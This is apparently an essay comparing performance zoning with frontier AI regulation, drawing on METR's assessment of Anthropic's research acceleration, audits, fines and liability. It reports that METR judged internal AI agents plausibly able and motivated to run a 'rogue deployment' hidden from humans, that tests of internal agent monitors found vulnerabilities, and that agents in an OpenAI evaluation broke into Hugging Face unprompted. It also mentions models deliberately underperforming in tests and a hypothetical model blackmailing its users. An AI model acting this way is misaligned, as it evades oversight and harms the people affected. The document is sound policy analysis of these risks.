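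METR had published its own estimate five days earlier, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate.

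The published case centers on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes values above and below 2, the index alone cannot establish whether the pace had doubled. Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

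METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic's threshold requires only that automated research plausibly contributed much to a doubling, so the doubling is a harder condition to meet than AI's share of it.

The public had seen a more reassuring version of the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain below a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that describing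 the result as roughly 2 would have been more informative.

A plant owner who measures 69.7 decibels can likewise truthfully report being below a 70-decibel limit, but an inspector would want to know the exact reading.

In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One weakness was a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. After the November assessment but before the company's filing, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further than the organization had. She compared the assessment with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

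### What outside evaluators can see

METR called its access to Anthropic's research data unprecedented. It saw figures on training methods and computation, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. Its staff also conducted about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. That is about 28 weeks of work for one person. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens that METR used mostly to analyze data.

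Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from the assessment. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information could speed up other AI developers.

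The explanation is reasonable, since faster progress across the industry is part of the danger the threshold addresses. But METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it. Another expert might therefore draw a different conclusion from the same evidence, and for now the public has to rely on METR's reading.

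METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to a sabotage risk report were justified on balance. However, the number of redactions is not a good measure of openness. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 report, had no specific redactions to assess, but it found that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence.

Clarkstown also protected trade secrets. Applicants did not have to reveal secret processes, and the town would keep other information confidential on request. This secrecy did residents little harm, because an inspector could measure noise at the lot line without knowing how the factory made its products. At an AI company, the measurements themselves are often secret, and an outsider cannot estimate the pace of internal research without the company's data.

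Unlike a developer's own staff, who can see the whole company, outside evaluators see only what the developer agrees to show them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Because this finding concerns models already in internal use, a check just before public release would come too late to control them, much like a zoning inspection to approve a plant that is already running. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment.

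Outsiders can also find faults in a developer's own inspections. In 2026, METR employees took part in three-week tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents, and both tests found new vulnerabilities. But evaluators who hold a company's secrets become targets. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public computer systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

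UK AISI can test models without their usual safeguards, as it did in July, but depends on developers' cooperation. The European Commission, by contrast, has legal powers under the AI Act to demand documents from a developer and to evaluate its model, either directly or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

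### Proposals for regular audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes regular outside checks modeled partly on financial audits. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They would also choose their own testing criteria instead of only confirming the results of tests the company selected.

The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the second level, auditors see more of the company's private information, rely less on its statements and assess risks across the company. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

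Audit findings would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example after a major change to the model. Automated monitoring would cover the time between full audits, much as continuous recorders let a zoning board check a plant between visits.

To stay independent, auditors would disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor, and have to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A nonprofit body would oversee them under government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. Some of the proposal's contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, so their employers could gain from a larger market for audits. These contributors also know from experience how much developers control the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments.

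The proposal leaves open how to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. One option would be Clarkstown's arrangement, in which the applicant paid the consultants but the town chose them. Anthropic, by contrast, did not pay METR but controlled what METR could see and publish. Clarkstown's arrangement seems the better model for an inspector, because unpaid work is hard to sustain and a regulator can choose an auditor who does not depend on the company's goodwill.

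### Fines, deadlines and a lawsuit

A plant that stops complying with performance standards can lose the right to operate. The Parsippany-Troy Hills board could revoke a certificate if the plant violated the limits or any condition of its approval. In Wheeling, West Virginia, an owner has to keep meeting the standards to keep the zoning certificate, under a section of the city code titled *General Performance and Maintenance Standards*.

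In AI regulation, the European Commission comes closest to this power. Its authority to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice also agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

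California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The maximum fine under the act is $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, and $3 million for later ones. Illinois, unlike the other two states, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster says its law is the first in any state to do so.

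The American fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005 percent of revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million. States can fine a developer for failing to publish, report or follow a framework, but not for exceeding a capability limit, because their statutes do not set one.

California also sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit resembles the remedy the judge left open to James Beaver, who could still sue the mill in state court for nuisance. Such a case does not depend on a numerical limit, but it usually begins after someone has suffered harm.

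Litigation can also take a long time. DeCoals waited five years for a final decision on a tipple it had not been allowed to build. Anthropic released successive versions of Fable within about two months of each other in 2026, so a lawsuit that long could end long after the model in dispute had gone out of use.

### Plants and models that already exist

When a new standard takes effect, some existing plants usually already violate it. Most of the drafters in 1955 let such nonconforming uses continue. Chicago's proposal allowed an existing plant to stay above the noise limit but prohibited changes that would make it louder. Clarkstown exempted existing uses from the standards, except factories in residential districts. It also expected to create a special district with no standards for two businesses that bred laboratory rodents.

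Westover's ordinance also exempted an older coal tipple that had operated for many years in the zone where the town refused DeCoals. The Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia acknowledged that such exemptions cause a "substantial problem", but held that a town could protect existing businesses and still decide that "enough is enough".

Toxic gases were the exception. Chicago's proposed rule on toxic matter applied to plants whether they were established before or after the ordinance. The American Society of Planning Officials thought it illogical to let a plant keep emitting dangerous amounts just because it had been there first. A city could make this exception because it knew where every plant was. It could order the owner to install controls or stop work, and then send an inspector to check.

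A developer can change or withdraw a model on its own servers even more easily than a city can close a plant. Customers send requests to the developer's computers, so one change reaches every customer. The developer loses this control once it publishes the model's parameters, also called weights. Downloaded copies keep working even if the developer removes the original file, and nobody has a complete list of who holds them. A regulator can order websites to stop distributing the file and fine companies that still use it, but it cannot find every private copy. The Commission's power to recall a model is therefore much weaker after publication.

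Downloadable models thus come closest to a permanent nonconforming use. A city chooses to tolerate an old factory, but a government may have no practical way to remove a model that turns out to be dangerous. The exception that Chicago made for toxic gases would be most valuable for such models and hardest to enforce. Review before publication matters more for them than for any factory. OpenAI has done some review of this kind. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its recommendations on the company's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a downloadable model, and of what the company did in response.

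### What an AI enforcer has and lacks

The following ratings are inferences from the zoning examples and the state of AI regulation in December 2026.

| Condition for enforcement | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance before use | Partial | Developers test their models, but no official has to accept the results |
| Qualified inspectors | Partial | A few capable organizations exist, and annual audits begin in one state in 2028 |
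| Access to evidence | Partial | The EU can compel access; elsewhere it mostly depends on agreements |
| A limit that a court can apply | Mostly absent | The laws leave capability limits to developers, who mostly use words |
| Duties to report incidents | Present | California's is in force, and New York's begins in January |
| Power to stop a violation | Partial | The EU can order a withdrawal, which does not reach private copies |
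| Complaints from outsiders | Absent before release, partial after | Few outsiders see a model before its release |

Zoning enforcement depends heavily on complaints. Neighbors can hear a noisy plant without using a meter, and in Clarkstown the building inspector had to investigate any alleged violation, so the town did not need to watch every factory. But people outside an AI company seldom see a model before its release, and they cannot complain about a capability they don't know exists.

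Employees of AI companies are the nearest equivalent to a factory's neighbors, and SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers. But a resident of Clarkstown could complain about a hum without knowing the limit or working for the factory. An employee has to recognize a danger that may not have harmed anyone yet and report their own employer, which may have written the limit itself.

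## What became of performance zoning, and the rules used beside it

Many of the governments that adopted performance zoning later gave it up. *Performance-Based Planning* (Baker, Sipe and Gleeson, 2006), which compares its use in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, attributes this to the heavy administrative work. Where performance zoning survived, planners had usually combined it with traditional zones. The paper also reports that few people had evaluated the method, although many governments had used it.

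### American cities

Weinstein's *Performance Zoning: A Silver Anniversary Evaluation* (1998) gives a more favorable account of the American record. It found that most communities that had adopted performance zoning still used it in some form, and that others were still adopting it. Weinstein thought its greatest achievement was improving traditional zoning. The two findings are compatible if most communities kept parts of the method and dropped the rest. Kendig, who has drafted some 50 performance codes, reports that many ordinary codes now include standards for noise, lighting and vibration. O'Harrow's measured limits have therefore lasted better than the idea of zoning without lists of permitted uses.

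Under its earlier zoning system, Fort Collins, Colorado, did not automatically rule out any use, according to Reason's *Pruning the Plan*. The California planning newsletter CP&DR later reported, in *Zoning Ordinances Come Under Renewed Scrutiny*, that Fort Collins had cut the system back and that Tallahassee, Florida, had replaced its own with a traditional ordinance. By 2025, a draft of Fort Collins' *Article 4 Use Standards* prohibited every use that the code did not list or officials had not approved.

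Landowners in Tallahassee had complained that they needed engineers and other consultants to find out what they could build. Performance standards were also harder for city staff to apply. Lloyd Zola, a planning consultant quoted by CP&DR, pointed out that an entry-level employee can look up a business on a list, while a performance standard requires someone to measure and judge each case. But Zola also criticized lists, because cities were using the type of business as a substitute for asking questions such as how many truck trips it would generate.

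Samuel Staley, a researcher who favored performance standards, thought traditional zoning offered "an illusion of certainty" that communities found politically attractive. Chester County's planning commission warns that residents and officials may dislike not knowing where intensive development will go, although one of the county's townships, Newlin, has used performance zoning since 1990. Elliott's *Form-based Zoning Grows Up* (2014), a set of slides for a planning conference, places performance zoning in a period when zoning had become too flexible. Form-based codes, which came next, regulate the shape and position of buildings and make the result more predictable.

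### Queensland's ban on prohibitions

Queensland, Australia, went further than any American city. From March 1998 to December 2009, its Integrated Planning Act stopped local councils from prohibiting any kind of development outright. The state wanted a simpler system, since a project could previously have needed approvals under 23 acts. But some local plans written under the new act had more than 500 pages, according to McInerney's *Planning – A Risky Business?* (2017). The average plan had about 20 pages under the 1936 law and about 120 under a 1990 law.

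About 125 councils each had to write a new plan, with little guidance from the state. The last plans took effect in 2009, the year the state replaced the act. The councils' association estimated the cost of preparing the plans at about A$25 million, or roughly A$200,000 per council.

Frew, Baker and Donehue (2016), in *Performance based planning in Queensland*, examined 17 of the plans and, according to McInerney, interviewed 41 planning professionals. Most of the plans were hybrids. Because councils could not ban a use, they "bullet proofed" their codes by trying to foresee every unwelcome proposal and write a standard that would stop it. A council that wanted no nightclubs in a suburb could, for example, require them to be farther from the nearest home than any site there was. Over time this produced what the researchers call a "quasi-prohibition" plan, the opposite of what the act was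 for. They blame the drafting of the act and the lack of guidance. Mondaq's *Development regulation at the cross roads* similarly describes councils seeking absolute certainty because they feared the "prohibition on prohibitions".

Councils were also short of people. In a 2003 survey, 53 percent had difficulty attracting qualified planners and 42 percent had difficulty keeping them.

The 2009 law brought back limited prohibitions and gave councils a standard template, but by October 2015 only 21 of 77 councils had plans that followed it. A third law, passed in 2016, requires councils to approve many applications if the project meets the benchmarks in the council's code, even if the drafters never imagined such a project. McInerney expects nervous councils to respond by moving more activities into a second category, in which officials may consider almost any relevant matter. A strict duty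 to follow benchmarks can therefore lead drafters to use fewer of them.

Developers may have gained most from the confusion. *Anything goes?* (2017), a law article on the system's first twenty years, argues that planning decisions became much more discretionary, which helped developers who put economic development ahead of other goals. Limb and Feeney surveyed planners for *Great in Theory, but . . .* and found support for the method in principle but considerable trouble in practice. They suggest the choice of mechanism may matter less than trust, professionalism and how a community prepares its plan.

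Queensland's experience is weak evidence about whether decibel limits work, because most of its plans relied on zones and on prescriptive or subjective standards. It is better evidence about what happens when a legislature takes away the power to say no to development.

### New Zealand's 1,100 zones

New Zealand's Resource Management Act of 1991 was meant to regulate the effects of activities rather than the activities themselves. By the 2020s the country had more than 1,100 planning zones, each with its own rules, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *Better planning for a better New Zealand*. Officials had to consider even very minor effects. The ministry's example is a rule requiring homes to have a certain amount of storage space outside the bedrooms and kitchen. National guidance came too late to keep local plans consistent, and councils without good data often decided case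 by case.

In its *Speech to the Resource Management Law Association Conference* (2026), the government also complained that the cost of getting consents had risen 70 percent over a decade. It said that most environmental measures had worsened since 1991 and that two-thirds of rivers had impaired ecological health.

Parliament replaced the act on September 22, 2026. *RMA era ends as new system passes Parliament* (2026) reports that under the two new laws, 17 regional plans will replace more than 100 planning documents, and that officials expect to eliminate about 45 percent of applications for consents and permits. Councils will normally have to use nationally standardized zones. The planning law still covers noise, vibration and shading, but not private views, the internal layout of buildings or harm to competing businesses. National and regional authorities will set limits to protect human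 health and ecosystems. According to *New planning laws receive Royal assent* (2026), the government expects the system to be fully operational in 2029 and 2030, so nobody can judge the results yet.

Opposition parties warned that the system could be unworkable, raise local taxes and weaken protection for rivers and air, according to News Wire's *Resource Management Act replaced after 35 years* (2026). Toop (2026) predicts more pollution in *RMA reaction*, a Greenpeace statement. Joanne Clapcott, president of the New Zealand Freshwater Sciences Society, makes the most specific criticism, in Almeida's *RMA reforms set to become law* (2026). She objects that officials may weigh environmental limits against social and economic considerations, which she thinks could repeat the gradual decisions that helped damage rivers and lakes.

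A late amendment supports her concern. In August, the government removed provisions for caps on resource use and made "action plans" the main response when a limit is at risk of being exceeded. It said in *A more practical planning system for food and fibre production* (2026) that the change adds flexibility without threatening core protections. Clapcott wants action that prevents breaches instead of responding to damage. Whether an action plan prevents breaches will depend on how early it starts and whether anyone has to follow it.

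The new laws also have the problem of many small sources. Authorities will generally ignore effects that are "less than minor", though the ministry notes that these can add up.

### What went wrong

Most of these failures came from how the rules were written and from politics, rather than from measurement. Queensland's main problem was drafting, made worse by a shortage of planners. In New Zealand, local authorities wrote too many different rules. Politics mattered everywhere, because residents wanted certainty and officials wanted to keep control over unpopular projects. The evaluations do not describe places that gave up because their sound meters were unreliable, although New Zealand lacked good environmental data and measurement was expensive for landowners in Tallahassee.

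The zoning record is only a partial guide to AI. Frontier AI has the measurement problems that zoning mostly avoided, so better-drafted rules would not be enough. But the administrative burden that ended many zoning experiments should be easier to bear. A town has to assess every workshop and housing estate, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier companies in the United States, all of them able to pay for testing.

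Each AI company chooses the categories and wording of its own safety framework, so the frameworks resemble New Zealand's zones on a smaller scale. Governments could standardize the categories, baselines and reporting without waiting for better tests. These comparisons and the pairings of zoning and AI rules below are inferences.

### Prohibitions by name

Queensland's experience is an argument for letting regulators ban some things openly. Otherwise, they may write limits that nobody can meet and present them as neutral standards. O'Harrow also expected some industries to remain on a prohibited list.

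In AI law, the closest equivalent is a banned use. The EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. To enforce such a ban, an official needs to establish what someone did with a system but doesn't need to know the most it could do, so weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance in tests no longer matter.

Rules based on use have the same weakness that led planners away from lists, because someone has to name each activity in advance and decide what falls under the name. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that attached duties to uses of AI instead of banning them. The bill covered decisions with a material effect on a person's access to employment and other opportunities. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed a risk management plan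 and an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

A ban on uses also assumes that a user chose the harmful act. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, nobody had told the agents in OpenAI's evaluation to break in. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same point about a system that might blackmail its own users, who would be the victims and usually could not detect the danger beforehand.

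### Required designs and security measures

Zoning codes have always specified some physical precautions. Kendig's model codes require buffer yards, which are strips of open or planted land whose size depends on how much nuisance one district is likely to cause the district beside it. An inspector can check a buffer yard with a tape measure before a factory opens.

An AI rule could likewise require a developer to encrypt a model's parameters, or ensure that no single employee can copy them. An auditor could check either measure without knowing what the model can do. Such rules also cover dangers that no test of a model would reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that fails to protect an important algorithm, which a foreign government then steals and uses to train its own models. Another company might hire someone who sabotages its internal safety systems.

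But a developer can install the required measure without achieving its purpose. Form-based codes have this problem. Kendig criticizes a model code that requires buildings to stand close to the street to enclose it, as in an old town center. The code allows surface parking, which takes up so much land that even a 64-story building would have less floor space than the area of its lot. In practice, he writes, builders can comply with short rows of squat buildings surrounded by parking. Form-based codes also contain no limits on noise or vibration.

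Containment during AI tests needs the same scrutiny. Before the July attack, OpenAI could have met a rule that merely required isolation, at least on paper. O'Harrow's fire test suggests specifying the barrier and then having someone try to break it. Security specialists can test the barrier with both human attackers and models, though the result again depends on how capable the attackers are.

Security requirements also become outdated as methods of attack change, so it would be risky to write detailed ones into a statute that takes years to amend. A legislature might also have to describe a particular algorithm in order to require protection for it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the description could give away the secret.

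### Nuisance law and liability

Nuisance law is older than zoning. In a private nuisance case, a judge or jury decides whether one person has unreasonably interfered with another's use of land. Neighbors can complain about a factory's low hum even if no ordinance limits low frequencies, and the court can consider the time of day, the neighborhood and how the factory operated. CP&DR reports that in the 1990s, researchers at the Reason Public Policy Institute wanted to base zoning's performance standards on nuisance law.

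Liability for AI has the same advantage, since the legislature does not need to choose a quantity or predict how harm will occur. Companies already have a general legal duty to take reasonable care. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made that duty more specific for catastrophic harms, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and would have let the attorney general seek damages if a developer's failure to take care caused such harm.

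Damages come after the harm, and they are also limited to what the company can pay. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and removes a 1 percent chance of $50 billion in damage. The expected saving to society is 0.01 × $50 billion, or $500 million, so the precaution is worth buying. But if the company has only $10 billion to lose, its own expected saving is 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million, so liability alone would give it a financial reason to skip the precaution. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but insurers would need to estimate probabilities that regulators cannot yet measure.

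Causation is also harder to prove. A homeowner can usually trace a noise to its source, but a person injured by an attack planned with AI may never learn which model the attacker used, or may be unable to show that the attacker would have failed without it. The AI company's records may contain the evidence, so liability works better if another rule requires the company to keep them.

Liability is therefore most useful for harms that occur often enough for courts to learn from them and that companies can afford to compensate. It is much weaker as the main protection against a pandemic, though even then the prospect of a lawsuit gives a company some reason to take precautions that no threshold requires.

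### Plans in place of limits

Management-based regulation, in which a firm plans for its own risks, is meant for cases where officials cannot say what level of performance is safe or cannot measure performance. A published safety framework can address a danger that nobody has a test for, and a company can revise it faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

The usual weakness is that a company writes a plan it can easily follow. An inspector can confirm that the company held every meeting and filed every report without learning whether the risk fell. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe some ways to make this harder, without endorsing any of them. A law could require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. It could also require outside audits of decisions that count as high-risk under the company's own rules or those of other companies in the industry. Using other companies'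 rules would stop a company from avoiding audits by defining high risk more narrowly than its competitors.

A regulator can also prescribe how the company must assess the risk, but this brings back some of the rigidity that plans were supposed to avoid. Coglianese and Nash describe this problem for nuclear power plants. Regulators cannot count meltdowns to check whether a plant meets a safety target, so they rely on a computer simulation. If the regulator must approve the simulation, the firm may have little freedom left, even though the rule looks like a performance standard. AI evaluations could become rigid in the same way. With an approved list of tests, companies would be easier to compare but might stop looking for dangers outside the list.

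New Zealand's action plans combine the two approaches because a measured limit determines when an authority must have a plan. Capability thresholds work similarly when they trigger safeguards that the developer designs. In both cases, a precise limit achieves little if the plan it triggers is vague. Environmental authorities can at least keep sampling the river to check whether the plan is working.

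### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a legislature should regulate large frontier developers as companies, whether or not a particular model has crossed a threshold. They give the example of a rule covering anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI.

Part of their case concerns compute thresholds. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The count is also becoming harder to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed training run, or let a model keep learning after release. Lawmakers would have to decide which of these operations count,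 and states might decide differently.

Another flaw of a threshold based directly on dangerous abilities is that it gives a company a reason not to look for them, if finding one would bring the company under regulation. At present, the public depends heavily on these companies to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending rule removes the incentive not to look because it covers a company whatever its tests show.

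They also point to risks from a company's activities as a whole. A developer might have one highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each could pass a test alone, but the two together might be dangerous. For a similar reason, they compare AI with banking. A failure inside a bank can make its products risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself, whereas a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

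Under their approach, a company could have to report at regular intervals on new capabilities in any model it is training, storing or using. It would also report major decisions between those dates. Nobody would need to settle whether a modified model counts as new. The approach would also suit a case like Anthropic's declaration of November 2026, which concerned the company's research as a whole rather than a single model.

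Companies might try to avoid the rule by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find the other objection more serious, that dangerous abilities may spread to developers too small for the rule to cover. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a rate of improvement in algorithms that halves the computation an ability requires every nine months. If that rate continues, a training run that costs $1.6 billion today would cost $100 million in three years, even if chips did not get cheaper. A company could then afford it while staying far below the spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier, but they suggest investing heavily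 in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

Regulating companies also leaves much of the measurement problem unsolved, because someone still has to decide whether a reported ability is dangerous and whether the safeguards are adequate. The approach mainly ensures that the law already applies when those questions arise. California's SB 53 partly takes this approach. It places duties on developers, but decides which developers it covers by the amount of computation used to train their models.

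### Penn Station and the floor-area formula

Alexandros Washburn, a former chief urban designer of New York City, has a more basic objection to governing AI by numbers. Common Edge's *An Urban Designer Wants to Civilize AI the Way Cities Create Citizens* summarizes the argument from his book *Chatting With Barbarians*. It is one of the few works to draw lessons for AI from zoning.

New York's zoning law of 1916 controlled the shape of buildings. A building could rise to a height that depended on the width of the street, and above that height it had to step back to let in light. A tower that covered no more than a quarter of its lot could be any height. In 1961 the city gave each lot a floor area ratio, the permitted floor space divided by the lot's area. With a ratio of 10, a 100,000-square-foot lot could have a million square feet of floor space.

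Pennsylvania Station was a low building on a huge site, so it used only a small part of its allowance. In Washburn's account, the unused space was too valuable for a struggling railroad to ignore, and the formula had doomed the station before protesters gathered to save it. Demolition began in 1963. He describes this as "collapse is not choice", meaning that the railroad seemed to decide, but the rules had left it only one sensible course.

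He thinks AI developers are repeating the mistake by adding more and more restrictions. To test the idea, he simulated part of Manhattan with AI agents. He instructed one agent to build for the long term, but it kept trading property because trading paid better and building was expensive.

Washburn is right that people respond to a limit by looking for the most profitable way to comply. A plant could meet Chicago's proposed dust limit by buying land. A developer can keep a training run just under 10²⁶ operations and let the finished model compute for longer when it answers. The simulation suggests that instructions may fail when the surroundings reward something else. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single agent in a simulation its critic designed.

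Penn Station is a less convincing example than it first appears. The 1916 law already allowed a 40-story tower on a quarter of the lot, which has a floor area ratio of 40 × 0.25 = 10, as much floor space as the 1961 formula allowed. The railroad therefore already had a financial reason to replace a low building. The new ratio may have made the unused space easier to calculate and sell, but it did not create the whole incentive. The 1916 law was also numerical, and Washburn admires it because its numbers left architects more freedom.

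Washburn prefers "nourishing constraints", which slow people down and make them consider a choice without removing it. He acknowledges that he has no blueprint, but he proposes five questions for judging whether AI is developing well, including whether an agent's gains also benefit its neighbors and whether cooperation increases over time. An official using these questions would have to define and measure cooperation, which is at least as hard as measuring a capability.

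If a city removes numerical standards without replacing them, officials have to decide each case, and developers adjust their proposals to how the officials decide. Kendig describes how this happened with conditional uses, which a zoning board may approve, refuse or change after a hearing. Cities first used them for landfills, mines and other necessary nuisances. Officials liked the power and extended it to gas stations, fast-food restaurants and apartments. The board is supposed to weigh expert evidence, but Kendig writes that it often counts the speakers on each side, and that developers ask for more than they want so that they have something to give up.

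Kendig has spent his career promoting the alternative, but the Queensland article also criticizes discretion. A large AI company would have an advantage in such negotiations because it has more technical staff than the regulator and controls most of the evidence. A published limit can be badly chosen, and companies will design around it, but outsiders can at least see where it is, check who has crossed it and argue for a better one.

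Kendig's own codes reduce the need for hearings by allowing what he calls limited uses. The code names an activity that needs special care and sets objective standards for it, and an owner who meets them may go ahead. An AI law could treat automated biology laboratories the same way, requiring screening of orders and a secure record of the model's instructions, and allowing any operator that meets those conditions to proceed. The conditions would apply without the regulator first having to decide how capable the model is.
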